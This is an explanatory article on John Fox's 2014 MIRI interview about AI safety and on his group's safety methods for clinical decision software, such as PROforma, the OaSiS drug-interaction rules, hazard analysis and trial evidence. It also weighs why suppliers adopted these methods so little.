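# John Fox's 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser on AI safety

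## The interview, the two speakers and the terms they used

*John Fox on AI safety* is an interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, published on its blog on 4 September 2014. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked six questions of John Fox, an Oxford professor who had been building artificial intelligence for doctors since the 1970s. They discussed how to make medical decision software safe, why the companies that sell it had shown little interest in doing so, and whether anyone could guarantee the safety of a far more general AI.

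The interview is under 2,000 words long, and one answer takes up about a third of it. Muehlhauser twice quotes Fox back to him using "you write", so the two probably corresponded instead of talking. The interview drew little notice at the time. Muehlhauser gave it half a line in *MIRI's October Newsletter* (2014), though it was the only one of four new interviews that he named there. Brent (2014), who forwarded the post to a mailing list the day after it appeared, remarked that AI ranked "well below natural stupidity" as a threat.

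### John Fox

Fox came to computing from psychology. He trained at Durham and then at Cambridge, where the psychologist Donald Broadbent supervised his doctorate, according to *Recollections of John Fox* by Wyatt (2022), a doctor who had known Fox since 1985. Fox then spent two years in the United States, first at Carnegie Mellon University with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, then at Cornell. Newell and Simon, who were among the founders of AI, modelled human thought as the step-by-step handling of symbols, and Fox kept that approach for the rest of his career. He returned to Britain in 1975, took a post with the Medical Research Council in Sheffield and began to apply his theories to medical decisions.

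In 1981 Fox joined the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, a charity that later became part of Cancer Research UK. According to Wyatt, Fox persuaded the fund's director, Walter Bodmer, to move his programming group out of the unit that ran computing for other scientists and make it a separate research laboratory. One of its early projects, developed with Oxford University Press in the late 1980s, was the Oxford System of Medicine, a tool for general practitioners. The system stored many thousands of medical facts and a handful of general rules for reasoning about them.

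That design shows what Fox usually meant by AI. People write medical knowledge in logical form, the program draws conclusions from it, and a doctor can inspect the steps. Over the following decades, most of the field moved towards programs that learn from data instead. Wyatt credits Fox's approach with anticipating later worries about safety and about whether anyone can interpret what a system does.

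Fox was writing about safety well before the interview. In *Safe expert systems*, an editorial for a journal he had founded, Fox (1990) reported growing concern about computer-made catastrophes "whose causes cannot be established". He wanted people to be able to trace the reasons for any error and, where practical, a skilled supervisor to be able to overrule the machine. He worked on the problem at length in Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED), a British research project of the early 1990s. Its main product was a book with Subrata Das, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, published in July 2000 with a foreword by Simon. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, a notice to fellow researchers, Fox (2001) described the book's three parts: the first on PROforma, his laboratory's formal language for clinical decisions and care plans, the second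 on safety and how logic can contribute to it, and the third on the mathematics.

He moved to Oxford's engineering department in 2007. He also co-founded several companies, including InferMed and Deontics, to sell software built on his laboratory's work, so he had been a commercial supplier himself when he complained about them in the interview. Fox died of cancer in late August 2021, as Digital Health reported in *A tribute to 'inspiring, witty and pioneering' John Fox* (2021). Grando, Coiera and colleagues (2021) took the title of his book for their obituary, *In Memoriam. Safe, Sound and Profound*.

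### Luke Muehlhauser and MIRI in 2014

Muehlhauser joined MIRI as a research fellow in 2011 and led it until mid-2015. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) states that its core goal was "to help create a new field of research" on getting good outcomes from future AI agents with very general abilities, including the ability to improve themselves. MIRI was tiny for such a goal, with one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. It raised about $1.24 million in contributions in 2014.

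Interviews let MIRI's small staff learn from outsiders in little time. Each took a few hours of staff time, while an in-depth analysis could take 60 hours. MIRI published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013 and 54 in 2014. In MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014), Muehlhauser explained that he wanted to test MIRI's assumptions, understand people who might disagree with those assumptions, and get to know researchers who might one day contribute.

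Muehlhauser had a more specific reason to seek out people who build dependable systems. In notes from a January 2014 conversation with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt (MIRI, 2014), he said he had met many AI scientists who thought human-level AI was feasible within 50 years, yet wrote as if strong safety guarantees would come fairly easily. He found this "very counterintuitive". One way to check was to ask specialists who had tried to provide such guarantees, and the series included several, such as Greg Morrisett on secure software and Armando Tacchella on proving properties of control systems.

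A year before the interview, Muehlhauser had quoted Fox's work at length in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), including a call by Fox and Das for an explicit "safety culture" in AI, and had thanked Fox for comments on the draft. The interview came out near the end of MIRI's interview series. In mid-2014 MIRI had decided to give interviews a lower priority because it was learning less from each new one.

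### The six questions

Muehlhauser began by asking which safety challenges Fox had worked on over the past decade. Fox replied that since 2000 he had been testing the ideas in *Safe and Sound* by designing and deploying clinical systems, and that patient safety and ethics had always been among his main priorities.

Fox said the technology had worked in the clinic, but his attempts to get commercial products to follow ethical principles explicitly, and to manage safety actively while running, had not caught on. He called this "a serious cause for concern". He also said that his group's next systems would be much more autonomous, and that the problems they raised were starting to resemble those of the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that machines will surpass human intelligence and transform the world.

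Fox gave his longest answer to the third question, which asked what exactly others had failed to adopt. He described the RED project and said he had assumed at the time that AI developers would accept a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people their work may affect), just as makers of drugs and medical equipment do. He now thought this naïve. He said that suppliers had concentrated on winning and keeping customers, that most AI researchers treated safety as irrelevant or as science fiction, and that the business would probably need regulation.

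Fox had also said that technical overconfidence had led to "countless catastrophes", and Muehlhauser asked for examples. Fox's reply is the weakest part of the interview because he named no engineering failures. He talked about overconfidence as a cause of medical mistakes, about recent American and British "adventures around the world" and about polarised opinions on global warming. His footnote is a reading list on disasters, nuclear safety, doctors' errors and IT investment. He did not give a more relevant example until his next answer, when he mentioned the boiler explosions that came before steam engines had reliable speed governors.

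Muehlhauser asked whether people would work out how to make an AGI safe if they could one day build one. Fox expected "a hard road" and thought that guarantees of safety might be impossible in principle. He was much less worried about simple household and hospital robots, for which he thought existing engineering methods were probably good enough. He thought surgical robots would need a human surgeon in charge for the foreseeable future.

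Muehlhauser's last question was what artificial intelligence might learn from natural intelligence, and Fox returned to safety in his answer. He said that medicine is so broad that even very experienced doctors make a significant number of errors, and that a machine able to help across all of it would need a wide range of mental abilities. (The footnote to the claim about doctors cites an article on domestic robots, so it probably belongs to the previous answer.) Existing techniques, he said, can make a specialist system reliable in situations its designers foresee. Fox described himself as optimistic, but he saw no convincing reason to believe that those techniques could guarantee the safety of a "clinical super-intelligence", let alone of an AGI working in many fields.

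Muehlhauser asks questions throughout and never argues. Twice he takes a phrase Fox has used and asks for more detail. When Fox suggests that guarantees may be impossible in principle, Muehlhauser does not ask why, and his only response to Fox's closing doubts is "Thanks, John!" Readers who want to know where MIRI agreed or disagreed with Fox have to look at its other publications.

### The terms

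Both men were familiar with terms that most readers will not know, and Fox explained almost none of them. One medical task can illustrate most of the terms.

A **clinical decision support system** is software that applies medical knowledge to one patient's data and gives advice to a clinician. One such system, LISA, used technology from Fox's laboratory. Cancer Research UK announced it in *L.I.S.A. set to transform children’s cancer care* (2003). Children with leukaemia take chemotherapy for a long time, and doctors adjust the dose week by week according to blood counts. LISA helps doctors judge the right dose for each child, but the doctor makes the final decision.

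A **safety-critical system** is one whose failure or misuse can cause death, injury or other serious damage. Software that calculates chemotherapy doses is an example, since too high a dose can poison a child and too low a dose can let the cancer return. *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994) applies the term to every decision a cancer doctor makes, because the disease is severe and many of the treatments are toxic. Software that books the clinic's meeting rooms would not normally count.

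**HAZOP**, short for hazard and operability study, is a structured search by a team for the ways a design could cause harm. According to Haugen and Rausand, it began in the chemical industry, and engineers later extended it to other systems, including software. The team divides the design into small parts and examines each using a fixed list of guide words. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* lists seven: no, less, more, part of, as well as, reverse and other than. The team combines a guide word with a feature of the design to identify a possible deviation. For a dosing program, "more" and "dose" give an overdose. The team then asks what could cause the deviation (perhaps a child's weight typed in pounds instead of kilograms), what safeguards already exist and whether they are enough. The method needs no mathematics, but its success depends on what the team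 can imagine.

A **formal specification** is a statement in mathematical language of what a program must do. "The program should never advise a dangerous dose" is too vague to qualify. A formal version might have two clauses:

- for every patient record *p*, advised(*p*) ≤ limit(*p*);
- for every patient record *p*, if neutrophils(*p*) < *T*, then advised(*p*) = 0.

Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight infection, and *T* is the count below which treatment must pause. Someone with medical knowledge still has to choose *T* and define the limit.

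**Formal verification** is a proof that a program or model meets its formal specification. Testing the dosing program on a thousand patient records shows how it behaves on those thousand, while a proof covers every record the program could receive, including combinations no tester would think to try. Engineers have used such proofs on pacemakers, railway controls and flight software, which are among the examples Muehlhauser collected in his 2013 post on transparency. A proof does not show that the specification itself is correct, so if the function limit(*p*) contains a medical mistake, a program can meet the specification and still harm the patient.

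**Model checking** is formal verification in which a computer examines every reachable state of a model. For example, a model of a drug pump might include three yes-or-no facts: whether the pump holds a dose, whether a nurse has confirmed that dose, and whether the pump is running. These allow 2³ = 8 combinations. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every step that the model permits, and looks for a state in which the pump runs without confirmation. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there. Those steps might be that a nurse confirms a dose, the pump starts, and a doctor then changes the dose, which cancels the confirmation but does not stop the pump. Large models are difficult to check because *n* yes-or-no facts can produce 2ⁿ states. Thirty facts already allow more than a billion, so engineers have to simplify their models or find ways to examine many states at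 once.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a system able to work across many domains instead of one. LISA is at the opposite extreme, since it covers one group of drugs for one disease. The word "AGIs" in the interview linked to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), in which Muehlhauser listed several possible tests. One requires a robot to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee. He preferred a harder test from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in which a machine must be able to do the economically important jobs that people do. Fox's "clinical super-intelligence" falls between LISA and an AGI, as it would be highly capable across all of medicine but not necessarily outside it.

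Fox gives formal specification and model checking the least attention of all these terms. He names them in a single sentence, as techniques available "where software failures simply cannot be tolerated", and does not mention whether his own group had used them or what they had achieved. Readers have to turn to the group's papers for that. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, for instance, Fox and Thomson start from the premise that nobody can guarantee absolute safety, and they distinguish four main approaches to the quality and safety of such software.

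## How Fox's group built safety into clinical software

### The RED project

Through RED, Fox's group had three years and a share of £1.3 million to work on safety, with money from a British government programme on safety-critical systems. The trade publication Tech Monitor described the partners about a year after they began. Fox's employer, the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, supplied the theory of decision-making and planned an application for managing cancer patients. Lloyd's Register, which classifies ships by safety standards, was to develop another for assessing the safety of systems such as ships and nuclear power stations. Queen Mary and Westfield College, part of the University of London, studied how to represent general ideas such as "fail-safe" in a program. Integral Solutions, a firm specialising in expert systems, hoped to license the resulting tools to other developers. The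 law firm Masons examined who would be liable if the software caused harm, and how a developer could avoid accusations of negligence.

In MIRI's interview, Fox said RED aimed to develop a general design for autonomous agents that people could trust to make decisions and carry out plans "as reliably and safely as possible". He wanted such agents to be at least as competent as humans doing comparable tasks, a much weaker standard than guaranteed safety.

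### From a symptom to a treatment

RED built on a decision procedure that Fox's laboratory already had. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (Fox and Krause 2013), a 1991 conference paper that later went online, contrasted this procedure with classical decision theory, in which a decision-maker gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then picks the option with the highest expected value. Fox and Krause objected that doctors rarely have the probabilities, and that pain, survival and convenience are hard to put on one scale. They also objected that the theory starts from a fixed list of options, so it doesn't help anyone recognise that a decision is needed or work out the options.

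Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, illustrated the laboratory's alternative with a patient called Joan Smith. The full cycle has eight steps:

1. **Beliefs.** The program records that Joan is losing weight rapidly for no obvious reason.
2. **Goals.** An unexplained symptom creates a goal, which is to find its cause.
3. **Candidates.** The program uses medical knowledge to list possible causes.
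4. **Arguments.** It assembles reasons for and against each cause, and may request tests to get more.
5. **Ranking.** It combines the arguments into an order of preference.
6. **Commitment.** It accepts one candidate, here a gastric ulcer. That creates a new goal, to choose a treatment, and steps 3 to 5 begin again with treatments as the candidates.
7. **Plan.** It adopts the preferred treatment, which may have many stages.
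8. **Action.** Someone carries out each stage once its preconditions hold. New observations go back to step 1 and can overturn earlier decisions.

Commitment is the step where a program could do harm by acting too soon. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool proposed that a decision-maker commit when no further information would change the ranking of options, or when getting that information would cost more than a wrong decision.

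The arguments in step 4 have a precise form. Fox and Krause wrote each one as a triple (*P*, *S*, *G*). *P* is a proposition, such as "Joan has cancer". *S* is a sign showing how the argument bears on *P*, and in the simplest version it takes one of four values: confirmed, supported, opposed or eliminated. *G* is the grounds, meaning the facts used and the theory that connects them to *P*. The program then sorts the candidates by four rules:

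- A candidate is *conceivable* if no argument eliminates it.
- It is *possible* if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- It is *plausible* if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is *confirmed* if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

Suppose that Joan is elderly, has pain after meals, and has had some blood tests. The rules might then give these results:

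| Candidate | Arguments | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gastric ulcer | Pain after meals supports it | Plausible |
| Stomach cancer | Age with weight loss supports it; a normal blood count opposes it | Possible |
| Overactive thyroid | A normal thyroid test eliminates it | Ruled out |

If a doctor then sees an ulcer through an endoscope, that finding adds a confirming argument. The program records the grounds for every argument, so the doctor can also see why cancer is still on the list and ask for a biopsy.

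The rules are crude. One weak argument against a candidate moves it from plausible to possible, and ten strong ones have the same effect. Fox and Krause accepted that the categories were coarse, but thought that finer numbers often gave "illusory precision" when data were scarce. They had some evidence for this from a 1980 study, in which Fox and two colleagues compared a probabilistic program with a set of simple rules on about 400 patients, each with one of five gastrointestinal conditions. Both programs were right about 70% of the time, but the rules needed only half the available symptom data. Fox and Krause also cited a simulation by Chard, in which a purely symbolic program behaved differently from a probabilistic one only for diagnoses with a prior probability of 3% or less. That exception matters for safety because doctors can easily miss rare diseases too.

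### PROforma

At first the procedure was an informal theory, and its limits were unclear, as Fox recalled in *The CREDO stack*, a retrospective on the programme. The group therefore gave it a basis in formal logic and extended it from single decisions to plans and actions. PROforma came out of that work. In PROforma, an author writes a clinical procedure as a network of tasks, and Fox, Johns and colleagues (1996), in *PROforma*, defined four kinds:

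- An **enquiry** obtains information, such as a laboratory result.
- A **decision** contains the candidates, the rules for arguing about them, and "commitment rules" that determine when to choose.
- An **action** is something done outside the computer, such as giving an injection.
- A **plan** groups other tasks, usually in an order, and can include conditions for abandoning them.

A decision runs from considering candidates to committing to one, and a plan then covers what follows. Enquiries and actions connect the program to the clinic. The program's author first draws the network as a diagram, usually from a published guideline, and then fills in a template for each task. The template for a decision includes a field for the information the program must have before it can commit.

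Sutton, Taylor and Earle built a system for monitoring blood pressure at six pharmacies, described in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (2006). An enquiry collects the patient's data. Three decisions then determine whether the patient needs urgent referral, whether the medication should change, and when the next check is due. Possible actions include referring the patient urgently and asking for a return visit in two, four or eight weeks. The referral action can start only after the referral decision is complete, and only if the action's own preconditions hold, so completing a decision against referral cannot by itself trigger a referral.

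PROforma has two features useful to safety engineers that an ordinary program might lack. Its published definition states exactly how each operation changes the state of a procedure, so an engineer can work out what a guideline will do without relying on one programmer's account. It also supports what Fox, Johns and colleagues called "watchdogs", decisions that monitor the patient record for possible hazards while the rest of the procedure runs. Their program for acute asthma had two watchdogs.

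The group also hoped that doctors would be able to read PROforma and find mistakes in it. Fox called the language "clinician friendly" and wrote that clinicians could design and test applications themselves. However, Sutton, Taylor and Earle found that PROforma could express all the reasoning they needed but was inconvenient to read and write. For discussions with the doctor leading their project, they drew diagrams in UML, a general notation for software design, and later translated those into PROforma. Sutton had written the language's published definition with Fox, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation. Theirs was only one project, but translating diagrams into PROforma can introduce errors that the doctor who approved the diagrams may not be able to spot.

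### Checking what the clinician changes

PROforma systems did well in later trials, but careful advice does not protect a patient if the doctor then changes the treatment in a dangerous way. In 1994 Hammond, Harris, Subrata Das and Jeremy Wyatt published a set of general safety rules that could catch such changes, in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*. Das later wrote *Safe and Sound* with Fox, but Fox appears only in the 1994 paper's references and acknowledgements.

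They wrote the rules for OaSiS, a RED program that helped doctors follow the protocols of cancer trials. A cancer clinic might use as many as 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. Doctors have less freedom to depart from these than from ordinary guidelines. In *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*, Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996) pointed out that departures can spoil a trial's statistics as well as endanger patients.

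Hammond, Harris and colleagues analysed many protocols, talked to clinical and pharmacy staff, and looked for general reasons behind specific warnings. For example, users should shake one drug thoroughly before use but should not shake another. Both instructions follow from a single rule to warn the user whenever doing a necessary step incorrectly could be hazardous.

Another of their rules forbids making an existing hazard worse. Cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, can damage the kidneys. Chemotherapy also lowers the white cell count, which leaves patients open to serious infections. Suppose that a patient on cisplatin develops an infection and the doctor adds gentamicin, an antibiotic that can also harm the kidneys. The rule says not to perform one action during another if five conditions hold:

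1. The second action is a necessary part of the plan. (The plan requires cisplatin.)
2. The second action produces some effect. (Cisplatin damages the kidneys.)
3. That effect is potentially hazardous. (The kidneys could fail.)
4. The first action aggravates the effect or makes it more likely. (Gentamicin does.)
5. The first action has an alternative without the effect. (Other antibiotics are easier on the kidneys.)

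OaSiS recommends a treatment, which the doctor can modify. It handles the gentamicin order as a proposed update to a database of treatment decisions and checks every such update against the rule. All five conditions hold, so the order fails the check, and the doctor should replace it with a safer antibiotic.

Once the database contains the facts about each drug, the general rule covers gentamicin and cisplatin along with any other pair that fits, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each pair. The rule can catch a combination that nobody had considered, but only if someone has already recorded what each drug does. If the entry on gentamicin omits kidney damage, the software will not flag an order that combines it with cisplatin. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a follow-on project that planned to use these "safety axioms" against unforeseeable hazards,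 but that description overstates what the rule can do.

The fifth condition creates another gap, because the rule no longer applies if the infection resists every other antibiotic. The order then passes even though the danger to the kidneys is unchanged. A doctor might be right to give gentamicin in that case, but would still need a warning and a plan for protecting the kidneys. Hammond, Harris and colleagues had a separate rule for adding protective treatments, such as extra fluids before chemotherapy likely to cause vomiting.

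### Time and obligation

The rules in OaSiS first used an extended form of Horn clauses, which are simple logical rules of the form "A is true if B and C are true". Computers handle them efficiently, but Hammond, Harris and colleagues found that they left out two things.

One safety consideration was the order of events. Doctors give the drug taxol before cisplatin because the reverse order can cause a severe loss of white cells. Knowing only that a patient received both drugs is not enough to tell which came first. Doctors should also avoid giving gentamicin during cisplatin treatment or immediately afterward.

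The other was obligation. Suppose a protocol requires a kidney test after cisplatin. If a programmer writes this as "the patient has a kidney test if the patient has cisplatin", the program will conclude that the test has happened. The program needs a way to represent a duty that someone may have failed to carry out.

The authors therefore experimented with a modal logic, which adds operators that qualify a statement, for instance as obligatory or as true during a certain period. Each operator below has an example from the cisplatin case:

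| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| [SAFE]*a* | Action *a* is safe | False of giving gentamicin now |
| [AUTH]*a* | Someone has authorised *a* | The consultant approved a lower dose |
| [OBLG]*f* | *f* is obligatory | A kidney test before the next dose |
| [PREF](*a*, *b*) | *a* is preferable to *b* | Another antibiotic over gentamicin |
| [RECO]*a* | The program can recommend *a* | Extra fluids before treatment |
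| [*t*₁, *t*₂]*f* | *f* happens or holds from *t*₁ to *t*₂ | Cisplatin from 9:00 to 11:00 |

Separate operators let the program detect conflicts, such as when a consultant authorises an unsafe action or a nurse misses an obligatory one. The logic represents each action as a step from the present state of the world to another permissible state, which suits the care of a patient whose condition keeps changing.

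The extra expressiveness made automatic reasoning harder. The group could translate statements about time, safety, recommendation and authorisation into ordinary first-order logic, which has standard reasoning methods, but could not do this in general for obligation and preference. Standard methods could therefore handle a timed warning about gentamicin, but not necessarily the duty to test the kidneys. The work was still experimental in 1994, when OaSiS was about to have its first small evaluation in a clinic.

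### Matching the effort to the risk

Rules inside a program cannot help with hazards that its designers never considered. In 2003 Fox and Thomson proposed a development process for finding more of these hazards in advance. They did not think every product needed the most demanding methods. Engineers in industries such as power and aerospace aim for a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means putting effort into safety in proportion to the danger. For example, a developer should remove a serious hazard if it takes a week's work, but need not spend years on a remote and minor one. Fox and Thomson conceded that words such as "reasonable" are vague.

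Under their proposal, a team begins with a limited HAZOP and assigns the product to one of four levels:

- **Level 1:** its advice could cause significant, avoidable harm, for instance by recommending a drug that is dangerous for this patient.
- **Level 2:** its advice should cause no harm, but it could overlook a condition that needs treatment.
- **Level 3:** it should neither create nor miss a hazard, but it could fail to anticipate a later problem, for instance by not telling other staff what someone has done.
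- **Level 4:** no use or misuse of it has any identifiable effect on illness or death.

Fox and Thomson called the levels tentative. Oddly, the levels depend mainly on how the software contributes to harm, and much less on how bad or how likely the harm is. For example, a program that could overlook a fatal infection belongs at level 2, below one that could recommend a drug with a less serious side effect. The boundary above level 4 matters most in practice, because Fox and Thomson recommended a separate safety process for all three higher levels. A team that overlooks a hazard in its first, limited HAZOP might therefore skip that process.

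In the gentamicin example, a full HAZOP would identify the hazard that a doctor adds a drug toxic to the kidneys during cisplatin treatment. This would create a safety obligation, which the designers might meet by having the program check each new drug. Testers would then order gentamicin for a simulated patient on cisplatin and confirm that the program flags the order. The safety case would record the hazard, the design change and the argument that the change is sufficient. Users should be able to read a summary of the safety case within the program and get the full version on request.

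Safety work continues after release, since people may use the program in unexpected ways. Fox and Thomson suggested restricting some products to qualified users and keeping a log of decisions, like an aircraft's black box. They also proposed "guardian" functions, which would flag possible adverse events and intervene if a decision looked inappropriate or nobody had acted on a hazard. They did not specify whether intervening meant warning the doctor or blocking the order. The difference matters because a block might not leave room for the human override that Fox had called for in 1990.

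Fox and Thomson offered the whole scheme as a contribution to discussion and did not report any product that had gone through it.

### What verification can show about medical knowledge

Fox and Thomson thought that developers could formally verify some properties of a program's medical knowledge, at least partly by automatic means. One property is consistency. If one rule requires stopping chemotherapy when the neutrophil count is below 1.0 and another requires half the dose between 0.5 and 1.0, a checker can detect that the two conflict at 0.8. Another property is completeness in a technical sense. If the rules cover counts below 0.5 and above 1.0 but not those between, a checker can find the gap.

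Neither check shows that 0.5 or 1.0 is the right threshold. Fox and Thomson wrote that nobody can prove, even in principle, that a computer's medical knowledge is "clinically complete or objectively correct". Medical knowledge keeps changing, and research often reveals that established treatments are useless or dangerous. Experts also have to make judgements where the evidence is limited or ambiguous. A program can at best represent current professional and scientific opinion.

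For the medical content, Fox and Thomson relied on more ordinary methods. Competent reviewers should read the knowledge base and test the program on standard cases, and users should be able to report problems easily. Even then, a well-made program that works as intended can give bad advice to a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, or recommend a treatment that the local hospital cannot provide.

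Fox and Thomson also acknowledged that the stronger methods, formal specification and verification, are difficult and that few people have the skills to use them. These methods can also raise a supplier's costs, which weakens the commercial case for developing clinical products at all.

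## Trial results, weak adoption and the case for regulation

### What the trials measured

Fox told MIRI that his group's technologies had "proved to be clinically successful". *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials of seven systems that used PROforma or the ideas behind it.

| System | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CAPSULE | Prescribing by general practitioners | Decisions about 30% more accurate |
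| LISA | Chemotherapy doses for children with leukaemia | Departures from the protocol fell from 37% to zero |
| RAGs | Judging inherited risk of breast and ovarian cancer | Better family trees, risk assessments and decisions |
| CADMIUM | Reading mammograms | Fewer missed cancers and fewer false alarms |
| REACT | Planning care in genetic counselling | 7 of 8 geneticists sceptical before use, 7 of 8 supportive after |
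| Retrogram | Choosing drugs for HIV | Many more patients reached the target level of virus |
| TADS | Assessing suspected breast cancer | Potentially critical errors fell from 16 to 1 |

Retrogram is the only one for which the review reported a benefit to patients' health. The other six results concern clinicians' decisions or opinions.

The LISA result looks the most dramatic, but the clinicians were choosing doses for past cases, with no sick child or anxious parents in front of them. In a real clinic, some departures from a protocol are deliberate and justified, so a rate of zero would not necessarily be ideal. Fox and his co-authors called the trial "indicative rather than definitive" for this reason, though 35 of the 36 clinicians said they would use LISA if they could.

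The breast cancer trial is easier to judge because *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* (Patkar, Hurt and colleagues, 2006) describes its design in detail. TADS advised on how high the patient's genetic risk was, which images to take, which biopsy to do, and whether to refer or discharge her. The researchers adapted 15 hypothetical cases from real patients at Guy's Hospital and divided them into three sets of five. Each of 24 clinicians worked through one set with the program's advice and another without it. The researchers balanced the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

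That gave 120 imaginary patients in each condition. Clinicians departed from the guidelines at least once for 60 patients when they had no advice and for 16 when they did. Potentially critical errors, such as failing to biopsy a lump because the images looked normal, fell from 16 to one. In ten cases without advice and one with it, the clinician made a critical error and then discharged the patient, so colleagues would probably not have caught it. Most of the clinicians were consultant surgeons, and they averaged nine years of experience in breast cancer, so the program helped experts as well as beginners.

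The trial could not show what happens when the program is wrong. A panel of four consultants checked the medical knowledge in TADS and the cases, and decided what counted as an error. The program's recommendations matched the panel's on every decision in all 15 cases, so a clinician who accepted every recommendation without thinking would have had a perfect score. In a real clinic, where some advice will not suit the patient, the same habit could cause harm. Patkar and colleagues wanted a full randomised trial before anyone treated their results as definitive.

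### Sixty-five decisions

Breast cancer care involves far more than four decisions. Fox and colleagues counted about 65 points at which an error could endanger the patient or make her treatment less effective. If the chance of an error at each point is *p*, and errors are independent of one another, the share of patients whose care contains no errors is (1 − *p*)⁶⁵:

- with a 1% error rate, 0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52, or about half of patients;
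- with a 5% error rate, 0.95⁶⁵ ≈ 0.036, or between 3% and 4% of patients.

This is why the group valued modest improvements to each decision so highly. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of patients with error-free care from about one in 28 to one in two.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that errors still average 5%, but all of them fall on one patient in ten, whose clinicians are wrong half the time. Then 90% of patients get error-free care. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, since a badly run clinic or a complicated case tends to produce several errors together. Many errors are also harmless. In the TADS trial, the panel judged 44 of the 60 unsupported deviations to be minor.

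The same formula gives an estimate of what TADS could achieve. With advice, 16 of 120 patients had at least one deviation across four decisions, which implies an error rate of about 3.5% per decision. If clinicians did that well at all 65 decision points, only about one patient in ten would receive care with no deviations.

### Eight positive studies out of eight

Fox and his co-authors reported that all eight PROforma studies with quantitative results were positive. They wrote that the probability of this would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, if each study had an even chance of being positive.

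A coin toss is the wrong comparison, because the group's own paper cites a review in which decision support improved clinicians' performance in 62 of 97 trials (64%). At that rate, the probability of eight successes in a row is about 0.028, roughly seven times the group's figure. That would still be unusual if the eight studies were independent and a fair sample.

The more serious problem is bias, which this calculation cannot detect. Fox was an author of at least four of the trial reports. Several trials used simulated or past cases, and at least in the TADS trial the correct answers came from the same guidelines as the program's advice. Features like these could bias every study in the same direction, and eight positive results would then be not much more convincing than two or three. Selective publication would have a similar effect. If the group had run 12 studies and published only the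 eight positive ones, its real success rate would have been 67%, about the same as everyone else's. There is no sign that it did so, but the figure of 0.004 is valid only if it did not.

### Trials with real patients

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 108 studies with about 1.2 million patients. They excluded simulated patients and programs separate from the clinic's usual record system, so the TADS trial would not have qualified. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical control group, 39% of patients received that care, so decision support would raise the figure to about 45%. In the 30 trials that also reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, the median improvement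 was only 0.3 percentage points.

The results varied widely, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. In the best quarter of trials, the improvement ranged from 10 to 62 points. Smaller trials reported gains 3.7 points larger than bigger trials did, which is a reason to discount small trials like Fox's. But systems developed by the investigators themselves did no better than others, so evaluation by developers may matter less than a sceptic would expect. The nine trials in children's medicine had the largest gains, about 15 points above the rest, which is mildly encouraging for LISA.

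Most of these systems were much simpler than Fox's, and only a third combined two or more facts about the patient. Those that did gained 0.9 points more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These trials therefore give little reason to think that more elaborate reasoning alone would have produced much better results.

One possible reason for the small gains is alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to them. According to NHS England guidance, up to 95% of alerts can be inconsequential if designers set the threshold badly. This is a problem for the safety rules Fox's colleagues wrote for cancer care, because a general rule covering every pair of drugs can produce many warnings.

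The trials compared clinicians who had a program with clinicians who did not, so none of this evidence tests the safety methods themselves. To test the methods, someone would have to compare a program built using hazard analysis, safety rules and a safety case to a similar program built without them. The comparison would need to be very large. If a program gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases, a trial with 120 cases has an 89% chance of missing it. The existing trials therefore can't show whether Fox's safety work prevented serious harm or made no difference.

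### Why suppliers showed little interest

Fox's explanation was mainly about incentives. He said that proving a drug safe is expensive and may also reveal that the drug works less well than its maker claims. "It's the same with AI," he told MIRI. He gave no figures and named no companies, but he and Thomson had found some evidence for this view in 2003. Many decision systems then available seemed to rely on disclaimers for legal protection, and a disclaimer costs far less than a hazard study. One supplier offered its software "AS IS", with no warranty that it was accurate or fit for any purpose.

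Buyers probably contributed to the problem. A hospital can find out whether its doctors like a program, but if dangerous recommendations are as rare as one in 10,000, it cannot easily tell which of two programs makes fewer of them. A supplier that pays for the safer design will therefore struggle to charge more for it.

Fox's account also leaves out how slowly decision support products spread. NHS England still describes uptake as inconsistent, and lists poor integration with patient records, alert fatigue and weak staff engagement among the barriers. According to Kwan and colleagues, fewer than 10% of US hospitals had electronic records in 2008. By 2015, after Congress introduced financial incentives, 75% had at least a basic system. Companies that could hardly sell decision support would have had little money to make it safer.

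Fox also blamed overconfidence. He said software developers always seemed sure that the worst would not happen, or that dealing with it was someone else's job. His examples in the interview were mostly about doctors and politicians, but his group's research contains better ones. Before the TADS trial, only six of the 24 clinicians thought decision support would improve their decisions, yet the clinicians then departed from the guidelines in half of the cases they handled without it. Most of the others were undecided, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. The group's figure of 0.004 is an example of overconfidence among developers, because it made the evidence for their own systems look stronger than it was.

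His last complaint, that most AI researchers saw safety as irrelevant or as science fiction, was an impression. He cited no survey.

### Duty of care

Fox concluded that scientists in the rest of AI have a duty of care, and that the AI business will probably need to be regulated much as medicines are.

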